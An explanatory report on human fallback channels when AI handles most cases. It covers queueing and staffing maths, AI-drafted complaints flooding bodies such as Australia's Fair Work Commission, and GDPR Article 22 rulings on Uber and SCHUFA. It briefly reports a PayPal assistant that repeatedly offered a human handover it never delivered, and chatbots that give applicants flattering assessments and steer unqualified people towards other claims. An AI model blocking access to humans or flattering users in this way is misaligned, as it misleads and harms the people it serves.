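# Human fallback channels when AI handles nearly every case

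## What a human fallback channel is and how it can fail

A human fallback channel is any way for a person dealing with an automated system to have a human take over, review or decide their case. Examples include the phone number at the foot of a benefit letter, the button in a chat window that brings in an agent, and the form for challenging a refused loan. Demand for these channels is strong even among people who like the automation. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said companies were easier to deal with when they used generative AI, and 87% said it was essential for companies using it to also offer a way to reach a human agent.

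### Contact, review and opt-out

Suppose a man's unemployment benefit does not arrive one month. His former employer sent him some leftover holiday pay and reported it late, so the national income register now lists him as employed, and the benefit office's software, which checks the register, has stopped his payment. This case is invented, but benefit systems ordinarily use income registers in this automated way. Norway's sickness benefit system, for instance, automatically collects an applicant's last three months of income from a register of employers' reports, according to *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025), a study of benefit systems in the EU and Norway for the EU agency Eurofound.

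Human contact means reaching a person to talk to, whether or not there has been a decision. Someone claiming a benefit will probably start by phoning, and may do so before applying, while waiting or after the money stops. Each call takes some minutes of staff time, so the office spends more as more people call, including those who ask something the website already answers. There is little legal basis for a right to human contact. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott recounts in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) that a White House initiative promised a federal rule in August 2024 that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no proposal followed. Individual states have begun to pass their own laws. A company may even charge for the conversation. Frontier Airlines, for example, adds $35 when a customer books by talking to an agent.

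Suppose he learns from the call only that the register lists him as employed. He then needs human review, in which a person re-examines a decision that a machine has made or recommended. The same phone line can offer both contact and review. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan through its website and lets the customer call to have a human reconsider. If the clerk explains the refusal without reopening the file, the customer has had contact but not review.

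Review can come before a decision takes effect or after it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who is part of making the decision, from a human who steps in only on request. With a human in the loop, the man's money keeps coming while a caseworker checks the register. If review comes only on request, he may already be short of rent when it begins. Keeping a human in the loop costs more, since somebody must look at every case, including those nobody would have complained about. Occasional spot checks are no substitute, according to draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Spot checks would let some decisions through with no check at all.

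The legal basis for review is firmer than for contact and lies mainly in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the article guarantees human intervention on request. This guarantee may not cover the man on unemployment benefit, because benefit offices generally act under legislation, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR does not specify the safeguards for decisions that legislation authorises. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, UK law now permits solely automated decisions by default unless they use sensitive categories of data, but organisations must let people make representations,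 obtain human intervention and contest the result. Critics of the change expect it to encourage token human involvement.

An opt-out comes earlier than either, letting a person choose, before any decision, to have a human handle the case instead of a machine. It might have helped the man on the day he applied, but it cannot restore a payment that has already stopped. A paper form is not necessarily an opt-out. Dubois and Peroni report that Finland's social insurance institution runs paper applications through software that identifies the applicant, the benefit and the type of attachment, so applying by post does not avoid automated processing. Unlike a phone line, a real opt-out requires the office to maintain a complete manual process with its own trained staff, and much of that cost remains even if only a handful of people choose it.

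The White House set out the idea in 2022 in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a now-archived set of non-binding principles. The Blueprint treats opting out, "where appropriate", and human fallback after an error as separate entitlements. Few binding versions exist. California will require businesses to offer an opt-out from significant automated decisions from 2027, though Elliott notes that a business can avoid this requirement by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

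### Four conditions for a working channel

Whichever form the man uses, four things have to go right before his money comes back.

A person who needs the fallback channel has to find it and get through to it. The failure when they can't is called blocked access, and it can look like good service. Elliott describes the case of Amy Pollick, a PayPal customer whose account hackers had emptied. The company's automated assistant could not process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. She also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. After two weeks of effort, she got an apology and her $125 back only when Elliott contacted the company himself.

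Access to a human can also fail in systems without a chatbot. According to the White House, Colorado's unemployment benefit system denied many people their benefits because it required applicants to have a smartphone to verify their identity and had no human alternative readily available. The Blueprint recommended testing the fallback on users who have trouble with the automated system, since they are the most likely to need it.

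Call centres track the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without reaching a human. The rate includes both customers whose problems the software solved and customers who gave up, so a high rate isn't always a success, though a manager may read it as one. Pollick's conversation with the PayPal assistant would have raised the rate.

The channel also needs enough staff to answer. Once staff are busy nearly all the time, waits grow much faster than the workload. If the queue is bad enough, people hang up, which has the same effect as a blocked line. The acceptable wait depends on what the person stands to lose. The White House Blueprint classed systems that can withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties as time-critical, and called for human help with them to be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm. A stopped benefit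 payment seems to belong in the same class. The Blueprint also called on operators to publish maximum waits as well as mean waits, which is sensible because a low average can hide a few people who wait for weeks.

The person who answers needs the information and the skill to judge the case. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should have suitable training in the system's logic and limitations and take into account the data behind the decision. For the man on unemployment benefit, the reviewer must be able to see the employer's late report and know that holiday pay from an old job doesn't mean he has a new one. A reviewer who sees only the words "in employment" on a screen can do little except agree. Agreeing without examining the case is rubber-stamping. Elsewhere, staff may be willing to examine the case but unable to, because the office has lost the skill.

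People with good information can still make the wrong decision because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Lazcoz and de Hert favour human intervention but name this bias as one of its limits. They describe people under pressure who receive risk rankings and cannot question the reasoning behind them.

One way to look for rubber-stamping is to measure the override rate, the share of reviewed machine outputs that the human reviewer changes, but careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 stopped payments and restore ten of them, an override rate of 1%. They caught every mistake if the software made only those ten, but missed at least ninety if it made a hundred. Finding out which happened requires an independent check of the same files. Surveys in which organisations describe their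 own checking help even less. In one that the ICO cites in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, but that figure doesn't show how often a check changes anything.

Finally, the human needs the authority to change the result. Without it, staff can only repeat what the system says. One of Elliott's readers tried to correct a doctor's appointment, got the same scripted phrase from the staff member each time, and accepted the wrong date. Formal authority may not be enough. The White House describes a patient who was unable to get pain medication because the hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she still did not get the medication.

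A correction also has to last. If a caseworker restores the man's payment but nobody corrects the register, the software may well stop it again the following month. The Blueprint therefore asked organisations to enter the new decision throughout the automated system and reverse the effects of the old one.

A channel needs all four conditions, so modest losses at each stage compound. If four in five of the people who reach each stage get past it, only about two in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41) reach a human who can judge the case and put it right.

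### When AI handles nearly every case

Organisations differ widely in how much they handle without a human, and the published figures count different things. Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* reports that, among guests who contacted support through the company's AI assistant, over 40% of issues were resolved without a human agent, up from roughly a third in the last quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the share was 45% of user inquiries by the August 2026 earnings call. At the software company Salesforce, AI agents had handled 4 million customer inquiries in 15 months, double the volume of the human agents, according to Fisher (2026) in *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*. That is about two inquiries in three, though "handled" is a looser standard than "resolved".

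Some figures for decisions are higher. Norway makes the widest use of automatic benefit decisions among the countries that Dubois and Peroni studied. Software made 70% of its sickness benefit decisions in December 2024, but caseworkers still assess every refusal. The American lending platform Upstart reported that 91% of its loans needed no human intervention from the company in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. That figure excludes applicants who got no loan, who have the most reason to want a review.

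Many offices automate far less than this. Dubois and Peroni report that about 3% of the 19 million benefit decisions at Finland's social security institution were automatic by 2020. In Sweden, the social insurance inspectorate found in 2026 that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of existing IT systems limit further automation, according to a summary by Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency. In the survey data that the ICO uses for Britain, only 1% of businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making solely automated decisions in 2024, though 10% of large firms did. The ICO attributes the low figure partly to the many organisations that class their systems as decision support because a person stays involved. If that person only rubber-stamps the output, however, the decision is solely automated in law, and the true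 share is higher than reported.

As the automated share rises, the cases left for humans become more unusual. According to Försäkringskassan's *När välfärden blir digital* ("When welfare goes digital", 2026), automated processes mainly decide cases that meet every condition, while staff handle cases that deviate or are more complex. In Norway, the cases left for staff include those of self-employed people and parents who change their working hours during leave. A late holiday payment that looks like a new job is a similar case. These cases take longer than the average case used to, and Dubois and Peroni warn that the people involved can be in particularly vulnerable situations and at risk of missing benefits they are entitled to.

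Budgets, however, tend to follow the number of cases. HR Dive reported in 2025 that Salesforce had reduced its customer support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 as AI took on inquiries, while customer satisfaction scores held steady. That cut of about 44% is smaller than the share of inquiries that AI agents have since taken, so Salesforce did not reduce staff in proportion to inquiries. An office that did would be short of staff, because removing the quick cases reduces the hours of work by less than the number of cases. Governments often promise to spend the savings on the hard cases. Dubois and Peroni found that promise in policy documents and strategies, but hardly any documented evidence of how organisations had used the staff and money they freed.

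The effect on skill is slower and harder to document. New caseworkers learn to recognize unusual files by working through hundreds of ordinary ones. Once software handles the ordinary files, trainees start with the unusual ones and have little to compare them with. An experienced reviewer who has found the software right two hundred times in a row also has little reason to look hard at the next case, which may be the one with the late holiday payment. Dubois and Peroni recommend training, which can replace some of the lost practice, along with a redesign of caseworkers' tasks, but training takes money from the same shrinking budget.

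A human fallback channel should be judged by whether the people who needed it could reach a human, how long they waited, and whether that human could change the outcome and did.

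## A worked example: waiting times when AI takes 95 per cent of contacts

How long people wait for a human depends on how many contacts reach the staff, how long each contact takes and how many staff are on duty. This example uses an invented benefit office with invented figures. Before AI, its phone line received 1,000 calls an hour, and the average call took 6 minutes, or a tenth of an hour. Multiplying the two gives a workload of 100 erlangs, which means that on average 100 staff were busy at any moment.

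The office then brings in an AI that handles 95% of contacts from start to finish. The remaining 50 contacts an hour are harder and take 12 minutes each, so the workload is 10 erlangs. The man whose benefit stopped because of some late holiday pay would be one of the 50.

### From 110 staff to 14

A hundred staff could not handle 100 erlangs, because people call at random moments. Some callers would find everyone busy, while at other times staff would sit idle, and that idle time can't be saved for later. The number of people who want to talk at once typically varies around its average by about the square root of that average, so planners use the square root to decide how many extra staff to add. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) gives the square-root staffing rule as staff = R + β√R, where R is the workload and β is a number that planners raise to make fewer callers wait. With β = 1,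 the old office needs 100 + 10 = 110 staff, and the new one needs 10 + 3.2 = 13.2, which rounds up to 14.

The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a caller has to wait at all. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, notes its use in sizing large call centres. For n staff and a workload of a erlangs, it is

C = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + T), where T = aⁿ ÷ (n! × (1 − a/n)).

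The terms before the last T are the relative chances of finding nobody busy, one person busy, and so on up to all but one. T is the relative chance of finding everyone busy. The mean wait, counting those who get straight through, is then

C × average contact length ÷ (n − a).

The divisor, n − a, is the average number of free staff. As the workload approaches the number of staff, the divisor approaches zero, so the wait rises sharply.

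For the old office, C is 0.24 and the mean wait is about 9 seconds. For the new one, C is 0.17 and the mean wait is 0.174 × 12 ÷ 4 = 0.52 minutes, or 31 seconds. Five callers in six get through to the new office at once, so callers would barely notice that it has 87% fewer staff.

Each human contact now costs much more, though. The old office paid for 110 hours of staff time to handle 1,000 contacts, or 6.6 minutes each. The new one pays for 14 hours to handle 50, or 16.8 minutes each. Most of the increase comes from the longer calls, and the rest from the margin, which is proportionally larger in a small team. An office that cut staff in proportion to contacts would keep five or six people to do work that occupies ten.

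### A small fall in containment

Suppose the AI now gets slightly worse, perhaps because the office has reworded a letter and people are asking about it in ways the AI can't handle. The office still has 14 staff.

| Containment rate | Contacts reaching staff per hour | Workload (erlangs) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 31 seconds |
| 94% | 60 | 12 | 2.9 minutes |
| 93.5% | 65 | 13 | 8.6 minutes |
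| 93% | 70 | 14 | grows without limit |
| 92% | 80 | 16 | grows without limit |

If AI takes 92% of contacts, 80 people an hour call and the staff can serve 70. After eight hours, 80 people are waiting, and the last of them still has more than an hour to wait. Without more staff, the service would soon break a rule that limits waits to fifteen minutes, like the one in California.

A one-point fall in containment gives the staff 20% more work, because ten more contacts an hour reach them. The change looks trivial to whoever monitors the AI, which now handles 940 contacts an hour instead of 950. The old team of 110 would have coped worse with a 20% rise, since it had a margin of only 10%. But it would have faced such a rise only if 200 more people an hour had called, whereas the new team faces one when the AI fails ten more people an hour.

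The table assumes that the extra contacts are as hard as the others. If they took 6 minutes each, the mean wait at 94% would be just over a minute, and the queue would start to grow without limit at 91% instead of 93%. Even 91% is only four points below the level the office planned for.

If the AI goes down entirely, the workload returns to 100 erlangs, about seven times what 14 people can handle. A one-hour outage leaves 86 person-hours of work undone. Once the AI is back, the team has about four person-hours to spare each hour, so it would need more than 21 hours to clear the backlog, unless the callers went back to the AI.

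### The price of spare staff

Tripling the team to 42 would keep the mean wait at about half a minute even if containment fell to 82%. The queue wouldn't grow without limit until containment fell to 79%. The office would still employ 68 fewer people (62%) than it did before AI.

On an ordinary day, however, only ten of the 42 staff are busy. A manager under pressure to save money will see 32 people with nothing to do, and the benefit of keeping them is visible only when the AI gets worse. An organisation that has automated this much can afford a generous human fallback channel, but the channel probably won't last unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes somebody pay for the idle time. Staff could spend some of that time checking the AI's decisions and stop when the phones get busy.

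### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that nobody hangs up, but real callers do. The queue at 92% would therefore level off once at least one caller in eight was giving up. The average wait might then look tolerable, depending on how the office counts callers who hang up. Some of them also call again, which adds to demand.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently when to call, but an office that posts 20,000 letters on Monday will get many of its calls on Wednesday. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) covers such bursty demand and uses margins between the square root of the workload and a fixed proportion of it. If the margin were the workload to the power of three quarters, for example, the new office would need 16 staff instead of 14, and the old one 132 instead of 110.

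The most serious omission is that an AI's failures tend to happen together. A clerk who misreads the rule on holiday pay affects only their own cases, but a software fault can stop hundreds of payments in one night. Everyone affected then calls a line where the AI may be working from the same wrong information, so the share of calls that need a human rises along with the number of calls.

### Four ways to stretch a small team

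Callbacks spare people the time on hold and let the office move work from a busy hour to a quiet one, but they don't fix a lasting shortage of staff. At 92% containment, the list of people to call back grows by ten an hour, exactly as the queue did. Callbacks also complicate the statistics, as we will see with the figures for the US Social Security phone line.

Reserve staff, who have other jobs in the same office but are trained to take calls, help more. At 94% containment, two of them cut the mean wait from 2.9 minutes to 37 seconds. A total outage would require more than 80, which few offices could find.

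Organisations can also share staff. Ten centres like the invented one need 140 people if each runs its own team. Together they have 100 erlangs of work, so 110 people would be enough, and the mean wait would fall to 17 seconds, because a busy spell in one centre usually coincides with a quiet one in another. The saving disappears if all ten use the same AI and it gets worse everywhere at once. At 94% containment, the shared workload rises to 120 erlangs and overwhelms the 110 staff, while ten separate teams of 14 would still answer in about three minutes. Shared staff also need access to each organisation's files and the authority to change its decisions. Alternatively, an organisation can keep a regular team and send the overflow to an outside contractor, though a contractor is even less likely to have that authority. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014)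 analyses this arrangement for centres that cannot predict demand.

Giving the human agents AI tools to shorten waiting times can instead lengthen them. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team in which AI drafts the work and a human checks it. The average task gets faster, but the human misses some errors, which later take a long time to repair. Waiting time depends on how much task lengths vary as well as on their average, so a few long repairs can outweigh the time saved on other tasks.

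Invented numbers in their formula show the effect. One worker receives a task every 15 minutes on average and spends exactly 12 minutes on each, so the mean wait is 24 minutes. With AI, each task takes 6 minutes, but one in ten goes wrong and needs another 48 minutes. The average time per task falls to 10.8 minutes, yet the mean wait rises to about 39 minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer who wants to keep the queue moving should check fewer of the AI's outputs as the queue grows, because every minute of checking makes everyone else wait longer. They derived this mathematically rather than by observing real reviewers, but it suggests that understaffing can lead even conscientious people to approve outputs without properly checking them. In their model, AI enables an overloaded team to keep up only if enough of the work goes through it, and if checking and repairs together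 take less human time than doing the work by hand.

Software can also adjust how many people it sends to a human. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats this as a single problem in which a platform decides how far to rely on its chatbot and where to put its limited staff, while learning how well the chatbot and the staff perform. Such a system could shorten the queue by letting fewer people into it, but those kept out benefit only if the chatbot solves their problem.

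### Whether the remaining contacts take longer

The 12 minutes in the example is an assumption. Few direct measurements compare call lengths before and after a centre adopts AI, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, gets many helpline calls every day about matters outside its remit or questions its website already answers, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). It is considering an AI voice agent to take calls first. If the agent handles the simple calls, the average length of the calls that reach staff will probably rise, even if no individual call gets longer.

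The handover may also make contacts longer. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models chatbots as gatekeepers to live agents, assumes they can't make a warm transfer, in which one agent briefs the next before passing on the customer. Without a briefing, the customer has to explain everything again. The workload depends as much on the length of contacts as on their number. With 50 contacts an hour, the 14 staff can't keep up once the average contact takes 16.8 minutes.

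The evidence is stronger for written cases. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 examples from 11 countries in which officials or credible outside sources attributed a surge in demand on a public service to people using AI. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the examples, and more numerous in 60%. Some letters in German social court cases ran to over 4,000 pages. British local government lawyers say that complaints which used to fill two pages are often ten times longer, according to *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, BriefTea's summary of reporting by The Guardian. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has started asking people to send "something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

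### Complaints and appeals written with AI

Many complaint and appeal systems have stayed affordable because few people use them. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments have often made their procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand, and that AI removes this limit. An appeal that once took a weekend to write now takes minutes. The AI in the invented office reduces the work for staff by answering the phone, but members of the public who use AI to write appeals increase it.

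The Fair Work Commission is the best-documented example. Most of its cases are about what employers did rather than what software decided, but people turn to it for a human decision. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business (2026). In the first ten months of the following year, it received almost as many as in all of 2024–25. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said nothing in the labour market explained the growth, which coincided with the spread of generative AI and of AI-sounding language in applications. Meanwhile, the Commission has to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). Its workload grew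 by more than 70% in three years, well above the 40% rise that the 14 staff in the example could absorb at most.

It is harder to establish how much of that rise AI caused. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that about 40% of applicants surveyed for the Commission had used generative AI. A 70% rise means that about 41% of today's work is additional. If the survey figure holds for all applicants, AI could explain the whole rise only if almost none of its users would have applied without it, which seems unlikely. But the survey figure may be too low, because Commission members saw signs of generative AI in 50–75% of cases. AI probably explains a large part of the rise, but not all of it.

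The research also describes how AI draws people in by making it easier to apply, giving applicants flattering assessments of their chances, and steering some who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a different kind of claim. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the resulting documents look professional whatever their merits, which Hatcher says makes weak cases harder to identify and dispose of quickly.

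Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes two decisions from August 2026 that show why the Commission can't simply turn such claims away. Someone had to read both files to tell the weak claim from the strong one. Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi employee, was three days short of the six months' service he needed to claim unfair dismissal. Staff told him about the problem within two days of his application, and the member hearing the case wrote to him twice. He responded with more AI-drafted arguments, lost at a hearing and had to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs. In the same month, a casual academic at Macquarie University who had prepared his submissions with AI won recognition as a part-time employee. He had no lawyer, and without AI he might never have brought the case.

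Other bodies report similar growth with less evidence about the cause. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office believes this is partly because chatbots recommend it to people looking for help. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, so much of the extra work may have been screening complaints that went no further. In Britain, complaints to The Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists housing reform and greater awareness of rights alongside AI. Complaints about English councils rose by 33% in a year to 27,625, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* (2026), which treats the rise as a reason to reform local services.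 Poor services could therefore explain some of that rise.

Schmitz and colleagues also make no causal claim, and some of the increases they chart began before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all the activity they found consisted of people using AI to write text and then submitting it themselves. They did not yet see evidence of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Such agents could raise volumes much further, since they would remove the remaining effort.

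Public bodies had responded in just over half of the 84 cases. In a quarter, they introduced AI tools, usually for one step such as sorting submissions. In 17%, they made submitting harder. Fees, caps and in-person appointments are quick to introduce and reduce demand, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they mostly deter poorer people and those who struggle with digital services. The Fair Work Commission has chosen milder measures. Since October 2026, applicants have had to disclose their use of AI and confirm that they have checked the result. The Commission is also withdrawing its paper forms for dismissal claims and aims to raise the share lodged through its online portal from 73% to about 99%, with exceptions for people who need accessibility adjustments. This saves staff time on every application, but anyone who finds the portal difficult will have to ask for an exception, possibly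 by calling the helpline.

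## Uber's automated driver suspensions and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR is Europe's main legal restriction on decisions that no human has examined. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine under the article so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings from passengers, which left those drivers unable to earn anything through the app. The authority concluded that no human had taken part in these decisions.

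### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The GDPR assigns a cross-border case to the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment, which for Uber is the Netherlands. The complaint also covered what Uber told drivers and where it sent their data, and those points were dealt with first, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

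The Dutch data protection authority did not rule on the automated suspensions until August 2026. Uber's software had temporarily suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for instance when it flagged them for taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Drivers with low ratings also faced temporary suspension, and permanent deactivation if their ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human intervened in any of these decisions. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

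The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this one at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023 for data transfers.

### Uber's reply

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also said the practice had affected few drivers, with 126 people in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber described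 the policies as "historic" and "discontinued years ago", and pointed to its human reviews and appeals process. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

The factual dispute is limited to low ratings. The authority says that software permanently closed some drivers' accounts over them, and Uber says that it never did. The appeal will have to settle that. On fraud, the authority's finding concerns temporary suspensions. Uber responded that they were short, but did not tell Reuters that a person had approved them.

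The figure of 126 covers only one year and one cause. It excludes the temporary suspensions and every fraud case, and the authority has not published a total. It is also hard to argue that human review of these 126 cases would have been impractical, since one employee could have spent a full working day on each and still had several months of the year left.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

In an earlier case, Uber did claim that people had examined the evidence. A group of London drivers, backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, sued Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on 4 April 2023, one of which concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud.

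The law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling, *Uber judgment*, sets out the procedure that Uber described. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of a risk team then examined the case under internal protocols, which required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court had accepted this description as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

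The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, it did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first block and then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. It held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver had a personal interview before the deactivation, which made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

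The court therefore gave more weight to one conversation than to two signatures. The ruling helps drivers, because a company that relies on human review now has to show what its reviewers did. But an interview proves only that somebody listened, which this report calls human contact. The court apparently accepted it as a sign of human review without asking whether the interviewer was free to keep the account open. A company could satisfy the ruling by holding short interviews and changing nothing else.

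The drivers also won a right to know how the software had evaluated them. Uber and Ola had argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained dismissals on workers, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a further ruling that October found Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

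### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2023) reads this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody has objected. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

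The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU interprets the word broadly, and according to the GDPR's preamble, it may include "a measure" with the relevant effects. A temporary suspension can therefore count as a decision, even if the company considers it a precaution during an investigation.

Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it is involved in more than a symbolic way (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, "Explain it to me one more time"). An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not meet this standard. An appeal does not make the original decision less automated, so Uber's point that drivers could dispute their suspensions does not answer the charge that software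 alone imposed them.

A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or refusing a benefit the law entitles them to. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. The London drivers' cases involved both kinds of effect, because Uber had ended their contracts and they could no longer work through the app. Choosing which advertisement to show someone generally has neither kind of effect.

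Even a decision that meets all these conditions is lawful if one of three exceptions applies. One allows automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well, but European regulators accept that volume can make it necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. This exception could become easier to use as automation spreads, because an organisation that has let most of its caseworkers go can truthfully say it has no other way to handle its cases.

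EU or national law may also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The remaining exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given, so a company can hardly rely on it where refusing means losing the work. All three exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Each of these rights is weak without the others. A driver accused of taking a detour needs to be able to explain that the road was closed to someone at the company who will consider the explanation and can withdraw the accusation. For decisions made under legislation, such as stopping an unemployment benefit, any such rights have to come from that legislation.

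### When a score is already a decision

Many organisations let software produce a score and leave the decision to somebody else. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the CJEU had to decide whether Article 22 covers such a score. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After it passed on negative information about a woman, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to share her data and delete anything incorrect. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

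The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with too low a score "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

The court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then have avoided Article 22 by splitting each decision between two firms. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning of "a risk of circumventing Article 22".

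The ruling extends well beyond credit, to any score or profile that one organisation produces and another relies on. A scoring company that relies on the contract or consent exception must also offer human intervention itself, even if it has never dealt with the public before. The customer may then need one person at the agency to correct the score and another at the bank to approve the loan.

The test is hard to apply in advance. According to Verfassungsblog, the same score could count as a decision if one bank relies on it alone, but not if another weighs it against other evidence. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. The court also did not say what share of refusals is enough for a score to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision, which would at least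 remove the agency's uncertainty.

National authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar systems. PPC Land lists an Austrian ruling in September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators, a German order in November 2025 requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

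### Article 22 under mass automation

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve its automated decisions. Suppose a company gives one employee 300 flagged accounts to approve in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds for each. If that counts as human involvement, Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions no longer applies, and neither does the right to human intervention on request. A driver could then be worse off with a careless reviewer than with an openly automated system that offered a proper review afterwards.

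The 2023 ruling confirmed that rubber-stamping a software decision does not count as human involvement under Article 22. But a driver who is told their account is closed cannot see whether anyone read the file. The London drivers needed a union, a specialist lawyer and two levels of court to find out.

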